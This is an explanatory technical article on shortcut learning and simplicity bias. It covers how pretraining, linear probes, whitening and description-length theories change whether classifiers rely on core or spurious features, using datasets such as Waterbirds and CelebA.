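# How Pretrained Representations Change Which Features Are Simple for Downstream Learners

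## Core features, shortcuts and what a pretrained network provides

A neural network that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds can use the bird's shape or the scenery behind it, since waterbirds such as gulls and ducks are mostly found near water. Both work on ordinary photographs, but when a duck stands in a forest, only its shape still gives the right answer. The shape is a *core feature*, a property of the input that determines the label and stays predictive when circumstances change. The scenery is a *spurious feature*, or shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Trained networks tend to rely on whichever feature is easier for them to use, which depends in part on what they have already learned. Engineers usually start with a network that has already gone through *pretraining* on a large general dataset, and this can change which feature is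 easier to use, for better or worse.

### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds around this example. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The rest are on the opposite background.

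Each combination of a label with a value of the spurious feature is a *group*, so Waterbirds has four. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give the training counts:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four group sizes in an order that would make waterbirds on water the largest group. That order must be backwards, because Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land.

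A rule that looked only at the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, which is 95%. Average accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a network uses the bird. *Worst-group accuracy* is a better one. For a classifier $f$, it is the lowest accuracy over the groups:

$$\min_{(y,a)} \; P\big(f(x)=y \mid \text{label } y,\ \text{background } a\big)$$

The background-only rule scores zero on this measure.

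Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the terms in that average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 (an image network) this way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the failure appeared only on new images.

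The 60% figure varies across experiments. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, while the standard-training runs of Kirichenko and colleagues averaged 74.9%. A gain in worst-group accuracy is therefore meaningful only relative to a baseline from the same study. Hill and colleagues also note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, so a difference of about a point near the top of the scale deserves little weight.

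In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the background shortcut does not work there. Methods such as Deep Feature Reweighting, which refits only a network's last layer, depend on held-out data like this.

### Simplicity bias

The bird's shape predicts the label better than the background does, even in the training set. Networks rely on the background anyway, and the usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to rely on features that are easy for them to use, even when other features predict as well or better.

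*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gave the starkest demonstration of simplicity bias. It counts a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, while four are needed if positives and negatives alternate in five bands along the line.

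Their best-known test, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten digit on top of a small color photograph. A zero always comes with a car and a one always comes with a truck, so either half of the image predicts the label. Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues then randomly swapped one half between test images so that it no longer predicted the label. Swapping the photographs left accuracy and the distribution of the networks' output scores unchanged, while swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The photographs were still learnable, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

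Trained networks relied on a simple feature even when complex features were more numerous or more accurate. In a synthetic dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all fully predictive, the networks used only the simple one. When Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy while seven-band features each allowed 100%, the networks still relied on the noisy feature and scored about 95%. The same networks reached 100% once the noisy feature was removed. So simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even on test data that resembles the training data.

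Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and small random initial weights. The input has $d$ coordinates. A single cut can separate the classes along one coordinate, the classes form three bands along another, and the rest are noise. After training, the weights on the first coordinate are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the banded one, and the banded weights have hardly changed.

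It is less clear how far this holds beyond constructed data. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real shortcuts are simple in this sense. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

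MNIST-CIFAR is also an extreme case, since nothing in its training data penalizes a network for ignoring the photograph. Kirichenko and colleagues let the digit disagree with the label in 1% or 5% of the training images. A linear classifier could then use the network's internal features to tell cars from trucks almost as well as a network trained only on the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and reports that networks trained on the MNIST-CIFAR task also learn the photograph half, as seen when only their top-ranked components are examined. A network may therefore compute a feature but make little use of it in its answers.

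### Representation, final layer and pretraining

That distinction follows from how these classifiers work. Most of the layers turn an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the *representation*. The final layer then scores each class with a weighted sum of those numbers, $W\phi(x)+b$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The final layer can only draw flat boundaries through the space of representations, so the earlier layers have to do anything more complex.

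Pretraining shapes $\phi$. In supervised pretraining, the network learns from human-supplied labels. The standard dataset is ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds started from ImageNet weights. In self-supervised pretraining, the training targets come from the unlabeled data itself. For example, the language model BERT learned by predicting words hidden from passages of books and English Wikipedia. In image-text pretraining, the network learns from pictures and the text that accompanies them.

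A *downstream learner* is a model trained for a particular task, either on top of the pretrained network or starting from it. The kind that takes the least compute is a *linear probe*, which freezes $\phi$ and fits only $W$ and $b$. *Full fine-tuning* continues training all the weights, so $\phi$ changes too. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy on the task's own data. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) nevertheless preferred linear probes for judging a representation, because fine-tuning adapts the representation to each dataset and can hide what the network failed to learn in pretraining.

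A small experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues illustrates how much a frozen representation affects which distinctions a linear classifier can learn. They trained a network only to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then refitted its last layer, a linear classifier, for other distinctions. The refitted network told sevens from nines with 92.5% accuracy and coats from dresses with 92.1%, but cars from trucks with only 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

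### How CLIP learns and classifies

Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model. They collected 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 terms, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term.

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which output vectors in a shared space. Each training batch contains 32,768 image-text pairs, and every image is compared with every text in the batch. The model is trained to pick out the text that came with each image and the image that came with each text. The loss falls as the vectors of true pairs become more similar in direction and those of false pairs become less similar. CLIP doesn't have to predict the exact words of a caption. Radford and colleagues tried that first and found that the model learned to recognize ImageNet classes much more slowly.

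*Zero-shot classification* reuses this matching ability with no training on the task. For each class the user writes a phrase such as "A photo of a duck", and the text network turns it into a vector $v_k$. The image network turns the picture into a vector $u(x)$. With both scaled to length one,

$$P(k \mid x) \propto \exp\big(s\; u(x)\cdot v_k\big),$$

where $s$ is a scale that CLIP learned in pretraining. The vectors $v_k$ play the part of the final layer's weights, so the text network in effect writes a linear classifier from a description. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way without using any of the dataset's training examples, which matches the original ResNet-50. The wording matters somewhat. A bare class name leaves "crane" ambiguous between the bird and the machine, and averaging over 80 different phrasings added 3.5 percentage points over a single one.

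On ImageNet, a linear probe on CLIP features needed 16 labeled images per class to match the classifier built from text on the same features. Radford and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since an image shows many things and a few examples may not be enough to tell which of them the label means. A photograph of a duck on a lake illustrates "duck" and "lake" equally well, whereas the word directly specifies the core feature.

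The word helps only if the representation already separates the thing it names. Zero-shot accuracy and linear-probe accuracy have a correlation of 0.82 across datasets. Zero-shot CLIP did badly at counting objects and at classifying satellite images. A zero-shot classifier never trains on the task's training set, so it cannot exploit a pattern found only there. It can still use a shortcut that the pretraining data and the test data share, as Radford and colleagues caution.

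### The datasets that recur

Besides Waterbirds, three datasets with known shortcuts appear throughout this literature. The percentages that follow come from the training counts of Hill and colleagues.

In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the spurious feature, because 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

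In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "no" or "never" in the second sentence. About 76% of pairs with such a word there are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest.

In the version of CivilComments from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is a mention of any of eight demographic identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. The correlation is much weaker here, with 16% of the comments that mention an identity being toxic, compared with 8% of the others. Kirichenko and colleagues still measured 92.1% accuracy on average and 55.6% on the worst group. Some papers merge the eight identities into one feature and others keep them separate, which changes the groups, so worst-group figures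 for CivilComments are not always comparable across papers.

ImageNet is used for testing as well as pretraining. Its own test images are *in-distribution*, meaning they come from the same source as the training data. Several companion sets are *out-of-distribution*, meaning they come from a different source. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes four of them. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs gathered by a similar procedure, and ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50 sketches for each class. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that ImageNet-trained models tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R contains non-photographic renditions. A fifth set, ObjectNet, shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

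*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) assembled a testbed of naturally shifted test sets and proposed *effective robustness*, which measures how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds the level predicted from its in-distribution accuracy, based on a set of baseline models. The drops in accuracy can be large. A ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on seven shifted sets as on the ImageNet validation set. Unlike Waterbirds, these sets have no shortcut labels, so a drop shows that something the model relied on has stopped working but doesn't identify it.

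### Simple relative to what?

Shah and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by counting the linear pieces a decision boundary needs in input space. By that count the shape of a bird is very complex, since separating ducks from sparrows by their pixel values takes many pieces. But a linear probe works on $\phi(x)$ rather than on pixels. If pretraining has produced a representation with a direction $w$ such that $w\cdot\phi(x)$ is positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, the same count in that representation is one, the lowest possible value.

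In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use a different measure, the number of bits needed to describe a predictor. They note that this number depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm can have any amount of prior knowledge about the task built into it. Pretraining is one way to build in that knowledge.

The background may also be a single direction in $\phi(x)$. The network that scored 60% on the worst group of Waterbirds was pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining by itself did not remove the shortcut. Each case requires checking whether the core feature or the shortcut is simpler in the representation the downstream learner starts from, and whether it stays simpler during further training.

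## How a representation makes some features cheap for a linear classifier

A pretrained network's representation may encode the shape of a bird and the scenery behind it along a single direction each. The two features are then equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure, which counts linear pieces, but a linear probe trained on Waterbirds may still rely much more on one than on the other. The difference comes from how far each feature spreads the representations apart. A feature with a large spread needs only a small weight to produce a confident prediction, and the usual ways of training a linear classifier favor small weights.

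### The classifier that training approaches

Take a frozen representation that gives each training example a vector $\phi_i$, with label $y_i=+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds. A linear classifier computes the score $w\cdot\phi_i$ and predicts its sign. The product $m_i = y_i\,w\cdot\phi_i$ is the example's *margin*, which is positive when the prediction is right. The standard loss for two classes is the logistic loss,

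$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big).$$

Suppose the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some $w$ classifies every training example correctly. Doubling that $w$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite $w$ minimizes it, and many different directions can bring it as close to zero as one likes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction gradient descent ends up in. Late in training, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-m_i}$, so the examples with the smallest margins dominate. They turn $w$ toward the *maximum-margin classifier*,

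$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot\phi_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Among the linear classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, the maximum-margin classifier has the smallest $\|w\|^2$, the sum of the squared weights. The loss does not include a penalty on $\|w\|^2$. The preference for this classifier comes from gradient descent and does not depend on the starting weights.

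Training approaches the theorem's limit slowly. The distance to the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so any real training run stops short of it. The optimizer also matters. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam did not converge to the maximum-margin classifier. The theorem covers a network's last layer once the features below it have stopped changing, as is the case for a linear probe.

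### Why directions of large variance are cheap

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite this cost so that its preference among features becomes visible. Center the representations at zero and compute their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its eigenvectors $u_k$ are perpendicular directions along which the representations vary without correlation, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $u_k$. *Whitening* rotates the data onto these directions and rescales each one to variance 1:

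$$z_k = \frac{u_k\cdot\phi}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}, \qquad v_k = \sqrt{\lambda_k}\;u_k\cdot w.$$

The two rescalings cancel, so the score is still $w\cdot\phi=\sum_k v_k z_k$. Since every $z_k$ has the same variance, $v_k$ measures how much the score depends on direction $k$. In these coordinates the cost is

$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If one direction has 25 times the variance of another, a linear classifier can depend on it to the same degree with a squared weight 25 times smaller. The maximum-margin classifier minimizes the squared norm of its weights, so it can prefer a high-variance direction even when a low-variance one separates the classes better in whitened coordinates.

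Researchers usually fit probes with an explicit $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\tau\|w\|^2$ to the loss for some constant $\tau$. The same substitution turns the penalty into $\tau\sum_k v_k^2/\lambda_k$, so the probe favors high-variance directions even without separable data or endless training. Ordinary validation may not correct this preference. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a trade-off between a model's test loss and its dependence on the spurious feature, so some dependence can improve in-distribution performance.

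Holstege and colleagues define simplicity accordingly. The *Rayleigh quotient* of a classifier is

$$\mathrm{rq}(w)=\frac{w^\top\Sigma\,w}{w^\top w},$$

the variance of its scores divided by its cost. A classifier that uses only direction $k$ has a quotient of $\lambda_k$, and one that mixes directions has a weighted average of their eigenvalues. The classifier with the higher quotient counts as simpler. This definition depends on the representation, because stretching it along one direction makes classifiers that use that direction simpler. Pretraining can do just that.

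### A worked example

Let the representation have only two coordinates. The core feature takes the values $\pm1$ and always equals the label. The shortcut takes the values $\pm5$. If the two always agree in training, every example is either $(1,5)$ with label $+1$ or $(-1,-5)$ with label $-1$, and the maximum-margin classifier is

$$\hat w=\frac{(1,5)}{1^2+5^2}=\frac{(1,5)}{26}.$$

On the training data, the core feature supplies $1/26$ of each score and the shortcut $25/26$. A five-fold difference in scale has become a 25-fold difference in influence, because the feature with the larger values also receives the larger weight. For a waterbird on land, which has the vector $(1,-5)$, the score is

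$$\frac{1-25}{1+25}\approx-0.92,$$

which is confidently wrong. If the core feature instead has scale 5 and the shortcut scale 1, the same calculation gives $+0.92$. The labels, the images and the training method are unchanged, and both features are perfectly readable in both cases. Only the scales differ.

Real training sets usually contain some conflicting examples, and in this two-coordinate example even one is enough to change the solution. A waterbird on land requires $w_{\text{core}}-5w_{\text{spur}}\ge1$, and a waterbird on water requires $w_{\text{core}}+5w_{\text{spur}}\ge1$. The smallest-norm solution to both is $w=(1,0)$, which ignores the shortcut however large its scale. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses this four-point dataset to show that the usual explanations of shortcut use are incomplete.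 Standard training on Waterbirds still produces models that rely on the background, even though the training set has 240 conflicting images.

What the two-coordinate picture leaves out is everything else in the representation. Each photograph also has accidental details of its own, and a classifier can use them to memorize it. Suppose the representation includes many such noise coordinates, and each example's noise vector has squared length 400. In high dimensions random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so putting weight on one example's noise hardly affects the score of any other. Let 50 training examples conflict with the shortcut. Two ways to fit the whole training set are:

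- Use the core feature alone, with weight 1. This costs $1^2=1$.
- Use the shortcut with weight $0.2$, which costs $0.04$ and gives the agreeing examples a margin of 1. The conflicting examples then have margin $-1$, so each needs another 2 from its own noise. That takes a weight vector of squared length $2^2/400=0.01$ per example, and the total is $0.04+50\times0.01=0.54$.

The shortcut requires a smaller squared weight norm than the core feature, even when the classifier must also memorize every exception, and this would remain true for up to 95 exceptions. If pretraining raises the core feature's scale to 5, however, the classifier can use that feature alone with a weight of 0.2. The squared norm is then 0.04, far less than the 0.54 required for the shortcut and its exceptions.

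The simplest solution combines the two routes. The lower rows of this table show it for the case where there are too many agreeing examples to be worth memorizing.

| | Core scale 1 | Core scale 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the core feature alone | 1 | 0.04 |
| Cost of the shortcut plus memorizing 50 exceptions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Core feature's share of the score on agreeing examples, best blend | 35% | 93% |
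| Average score on a new conflicting example, best blend | −0.30 | +0.86 |

At core scale 1, the classifier gets all 50 conflicting training examples right but most new ones wrong. The effect is milder on Waterbirds, where a network can fit every exception in the training set and still misclassify many new ones.

The comparison of weight norms comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. There, using the core feature takes a larger norm because the feature is noisy rather than small. A classifier that relies on it alone has to memorize a constant fraction of the training set, whereas one that relies on a cleaner shortcut has to memorize only the exceptions. They also tested the idea by training a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random nonlinear combinations of features from a frozen, pretrained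 ResNet-18. The lowest worst-group error on Waterbirds was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, too few to fit the training set. With enough combinations to fit it perfectly, the error was at least 42.4%. Training had already given the small groups extra weight in the loss, but this has no effect in the separable case because the constraint $m_i\ge1$ is the same whatever an example's weight.

A linear model can memorize its training examples even when it has fewer coordinates than examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates, including a perfect core feature of scale 1 and a shortcut of scale 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model fitted every training example. When the shortcut agreed with only 10% of test labels, accuracy fell below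 40% and was still not above chance after 50,000 passes through the data. They prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when few examples contradict the shortcut, the shortcut's scale is large enough, and there are enough noise coordinates relative to the number of exceptions.

Stopping training early does not solve the problem. In the two-feature example with 90% agreement, the first gradient step from zero weights moves the shortcut weight $5\times(0.9-0.1)=4$ times as far as the core weight. Multiplying each weight by its feature's scale gives the shortcut 20 times the core feature's influence on the score. Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish a geometric cause of failure, which is present in the maximum-margin solution, from a statistical cause, which arises because training is finite.

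### Testing the explanation by whitening

If unequal variances cause the preference, equalizing them before fitting the probe should weaken it. After whitening, every $\lambda_k$ is 1 and the penalty is $\sum_k v_k^2$. Holstege and colleagues show that minimizing this penalty is the same as choosing, among all classifiers with margins of at least 1, the one with the smallest average squared margin. A classifier that relies on the shortcut tends to have very unequal margins, large on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and small on exceptions, while one that uses the core feature can give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues had already proved that, for data like theirs with fewer coordinates than examples, a linear classifier with the same margin on every example must use only the core feature.

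Holstege and colleagues first tested whitening on 1,000 synthetic examples. The shortcut had a scale of 5 and agreed with the label 90% of the time, the core and shortcut features both had slight noise, and the noise coordinates had an average squared length of 400. Logistic regression relied more on the shortcut without whitening than with it. They derived a formula for the weights that the whitened classifier approaches when there are more noise coordinates than examples. The formula does not depend on the shortcut's scale, and for this simulation's settings it gives the core feature a contribution of about 0.97 and the shortcut about 0.02.

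On real data, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI, then froze each network and fitted a new probe to its representation. They compared three treatments of the representation: none, *standardization* (scaling each coordinate to variance 1 but leaving the correlations between coordinates unchanged), and whitening. No treatment used group labels, and they chose the penalty by validation accuracy averaged over the classes.

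On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no treatment and by 23.6 points over standardization. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not statistically significant. Newer networks gave similar results, except that standardization did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

The Waterbirds result supports the variance explanation, since the untreated probe aligned with the directions that had the largest eigenvalues and the whitened probe with directions that had much smaller ones. On MultiNLI, whitening also produced a less simple classifier, but worst-group accuracy barely changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in their sense, and may carry information that the task needs. A lower Rayleigh quotient helps only when the high-variance directions contain the shortcut.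 The representations had already been fine-tuned on the biased training sets, so the experiment shows how a probe responds to variances but not which variances came from pretraining. Holstege and colleagues also combined whitening with Deep Feature Reweighting, but the gains were less consistent.

Whitening also works poorly when the number of coordinates is close to the number of examples, because some estimated variances are then close to zero and dividing by them greatly inflates noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore used an estimator that corrects the eigenvalues individually.

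Whitening also cannot separate features that always agree. If the two features always agree in the noiseless example, all the training vectors lie on one line through $(1,5)$ and $(-1,-5)$. The covariance matrix then has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and rescaling the data along its eigenvector doesn't change the classifier's direction, so the waterbird on land still scores $-0.92$. Whitening works by magnifying the variance in the direction where the two features differ, and only examples where they disagree provide that variance. The theorem therefore requires a correlation below 1. As the correlation approaches 1, the core feature and the shortcut each contribute about 0.5 in its formula, so a conflicting example scores near zero.

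Whitening discards the information in the variances, whether it is misleading or useful. The resulting tie would be an improvement if the shortcut had the larger scale in the representation, but if pretraining had given the core feature the larger scale, the probe would have classified the conflicting example correctly without whitening.

### Decodable does not mean preferred

The scales in the worked example are given. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) studies how differences in scale arise when a network learns several features, and how they affect a classifier trained on top.

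Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to compute two unrelated features of strings of zeros and ones, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which no linear function of the inputs can compute. The networks learned both perfectly, even on new data. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance. When the researchers kept only the two directions of largest variance, a network's output was still perfect for the easy feature, but it was at chance for the hard one until they kept at least four directions.

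Lampinen and colleagues then trained new classifiers, starting from these pretrained representations, to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. They tested the classifiers on data where the features disagreed. When both features predicted the label only weakly, the classifiers relied on them equally. As the features became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. The results were similar for linear and nonlinear classifiers.

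The size of the weights each feature requires could explain this pattern. When two independent features are equally weak predictors, each adds evidence that the other lacks, so weighting that evidence equally gives the lowest loss. When either feature alone nearly determines the label, many combinations fit almost equally well, and the size of the weights determines which one the classifier learns.

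The experiment connects two meanings of "simple". The hard feature is complex in the sense of Shah and colleagues because computing it requires a nonlinear function of the input. By the last layer the network has computed it, and a linear classifier can read off either feature. But the difference in complexity has produced a difference in variance, which affects a downstream learner.

When the networks learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Features present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference follows from the definition of variance, because a feature that rarely changes contributes less variance even if it shifts the representation just as far.

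These were small networks trained on artificial tasks, and the bias was sometimes reversed. ResNets trained on images of single objects represented shape more strongly than color, even though color was easier to learn. Adding other objects to the images helped reverse this. How hard a feature was to learn therefore doesn't reliably predict how much variance it will have in a given network.

Researchers often test whether a representation contains a feature by measuring how accurately a trained probe predicts it. High accuracy shows that the feature is *decodable*, meaning that some direction separates its values. In the worked example, a probe trained on balanced data, where the shortcut is useless, puts all its weight on the core feature and classifies every example correctly. A probe trained on the same representation, but with data where the two features always agree, misclassifies every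 example where they conflict. Accuracy on balanced data therefore shows that a direction for the core feature exists, but which feature a classifier relies on depends on how easily it can use that direction compared with the alternatives in the downstream training set. How easily it can use each direction stays fixed only while the representation is frozen, since further training of the earlier layers changes the features.

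## Two theories of how pretraining changes what later training prefers

A linear probe cannot rescale pretrained features, but full fine-tuning can rescale them and learn new ones while fitting the labels. Predicting which feature fine-tuning will rely on therefore requires a measure of how hard each feature is for the whole network to use, and two theories provide one. The first, based on description length, uses the number of bits needed to specify a predictor, weighed against the predictor's errors. The second gives the exact solution that gradient descent reaches when a diagonal linear network, which is a very simple network, is pretrained and then fine-tuned.

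### The cost of a predictor in bits

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of $N$ training images to a receiver who already has the images. The sender can describe a predictor and then send only the information that the predictor fails to supply. A complicated predictor takes more bits to describe but leaves less to add. The *minimum description length* principle recommends the predictor with the lowest total, and Marty and colleagues propose that trained networks behave as if they followed it. On average over training sets of size $N$, the preferred predictor is

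$$\hat p_N=\arg\min_p\;\big[\,L(p)+N\,\Delta(p)\,\big].$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe $p$, and $\Delta(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the sender needs because $p$ differs from the true label probabilities. The sender describes $p$ once but sends the extra bits for every example, so small datasets favor simple predictors and large ones favor accurate predictors.

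Marty and colleagues compare three kinds of predictor for data from several *environments*, which are conditions that differ in how a shortcut relates to the label. The *shortcut predictor* uses an easy feature such as the scenery, which works because most of the data comes from one environment. The *robust predictor* uses only core features. The *Bayes-optimal predictor* uses everything in the input, including clues to the environment. For example, if a faint camera mark showed which nature reserve a photograph came from, this predictor would learn how the scenery relates to the label in each reserve. It has the lowest possible error on the training distribution, but it can fail in a reserve that was absent from the training data.

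An invented case shows how the preference changes with the amount of data. Let the shortcut predictor cost 100 bits with an excess of 0.20 bits per label, and the robust predictor 1,000 bits with an excess of 0.05. The totals are equal when

$$100+0.20N=1000+0.05N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N=\frac{900}{0.15}=6000.$$

The shortcut gives the shorter description below 6,000 examples, and the robust predictor does above that. Robustness also has an upper threshold. If the Bayes-optimal predictor takes 5,000 bits to describe and has no excess, it overtakes the robust predictor at $4000/0.05=80{,}000$ examples. More data therefore helps robustness up to a point, then leads the learner to rely on clues that are accurate but fragile.

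### The colored-digit test

To test these predictions, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. The digit's shape was the core feature, and its color was a shortcut whose meaning reversed between two environments.

In the first scenario, the digit always gave the right label and the color did so 75% of the time. A predictor that uses only the color needs about 0.81 bits per label however much data it has, while one that uses the digit eventually needs no bits for each new label. Networks with little training data relied mainly on color, and those with more relied on the digit.

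The second scenario tested the upper threshold. The two environments were equally common, so color alone did not predict the label, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels so that the digit predicted the label only 85% of the time. The right edge of each image carried one of 50 pixel patterns specific to its environment. A network that had memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment from the pattern and then use the color to predict every label, including the flipped ones. Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate amounts of data and then declined as the networks learned the patterns.

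Marty and colleagues repeated the test with different levels of noise and different numbers of patterns. They located each network's switch by shuffling one feature at a time across the test images and measuring the loss of accuracy. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because each of its candidate predictors uses a separate set of features.

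How much this agreement shows depends on how the researchers measured model cost. The shortest possible description of a network is not something anyone can compute, so they used *prequential coding*, in which a network trained on the first examples encodes the next ones, trains on those too, and so on. The model cost is then roughly the total excess loss before the network has learned the feature:

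$$L(p_N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_N(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_i(y_i\mid x_i)},$$

where $p_i$ is the predictor trained on the examples before the $i$-th. They computed this for each feature with the other features shuffled. A simple feature, by this measure, is one that the network learns from few examples. The test therefore shows that the speed at which a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it uses when both are present. It does not tie that preference to a notion of simplicity that is independent of the network.

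The sum is also only an estimate of description length, because every bit in the code encodes a label and none directly encodes the network's weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a closely related quantity is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights when the network fits its training data almost perfectly. The true description length may therefore be lower.

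Shah and colleagues found that networks kept using a noisy simple feature even when more complex ones allowed perfect accuracy. This result is harder for the description-length account to explain, because it fits only if the training set was still below the threshold. Marty and colleagues did not examine whether it was.

### How pretraining would move the thresholds

Marty and colleagues present their account of pretraining as an implication of the theory and do not test it, since all the networks in the colored-digit test started from random weights. In their account, a pretrained network already contains structure learned from other data, so the downstream learner's description can leave that structure out. If pretraining shortens the description of the robust predictor in the invented case from 1,000 bits to 250, the lower threshold falls from 6,000 examples to $150/0.15=1000$. If it shortens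 the description to less than the shortcut's 100 bits, the robust predictor beats the shortcut at every dataset size.

The same arithmetic can go the other way, because pretraining may also make the other predictors cheaper. With the excess costs held at 0.20, 0.05 and 0, the possibilities include:

| Effect of pretraining | Shortcut | Robust | Bayes-optimal | Range in which the robust predictor is cheapest |
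|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 bits | 1,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 6,000 to 80,000 examples |
| Cuts the robust cost | 100 bits | 250 bits | 5,000 bits | 1,000 to 95,000 examples |
| Cuts all costs by three quarters | 25 bits | 250 bits | 1,250 bits | 1,500 to 20,000 examples |
| Cuts the Bayes-optimal cost | 100 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,250 bits | None |

In the last row, the learner goes straight from the shortcut to the Bayes-optimal predictor at 5,750 examples. Reducing the number of bits needed to describe the shortcut matters much less in this case. The shortcut takes only 100 bits, so even reducing that to zero would raise the lower threshold only from 6,000 examples to about 6,700. The greater risk is that pretraining makes a complicated but unreliable cue easy to use.

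The idea that pretraining shortens descriptions is older than this theory. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) interprets pretraining as reducing the average description length of language tasks. Its measure, intrinsic dimension, is roughly the number of adjustable values that fine-tuning needs to reach good performance. Pretrained models with lower intrinsic dimension had higher accuracy and smaller relative gaps between training and test performance. But a lower average across tasks doesn't show which of two competing predictors becomes shorter to describe on a given task.

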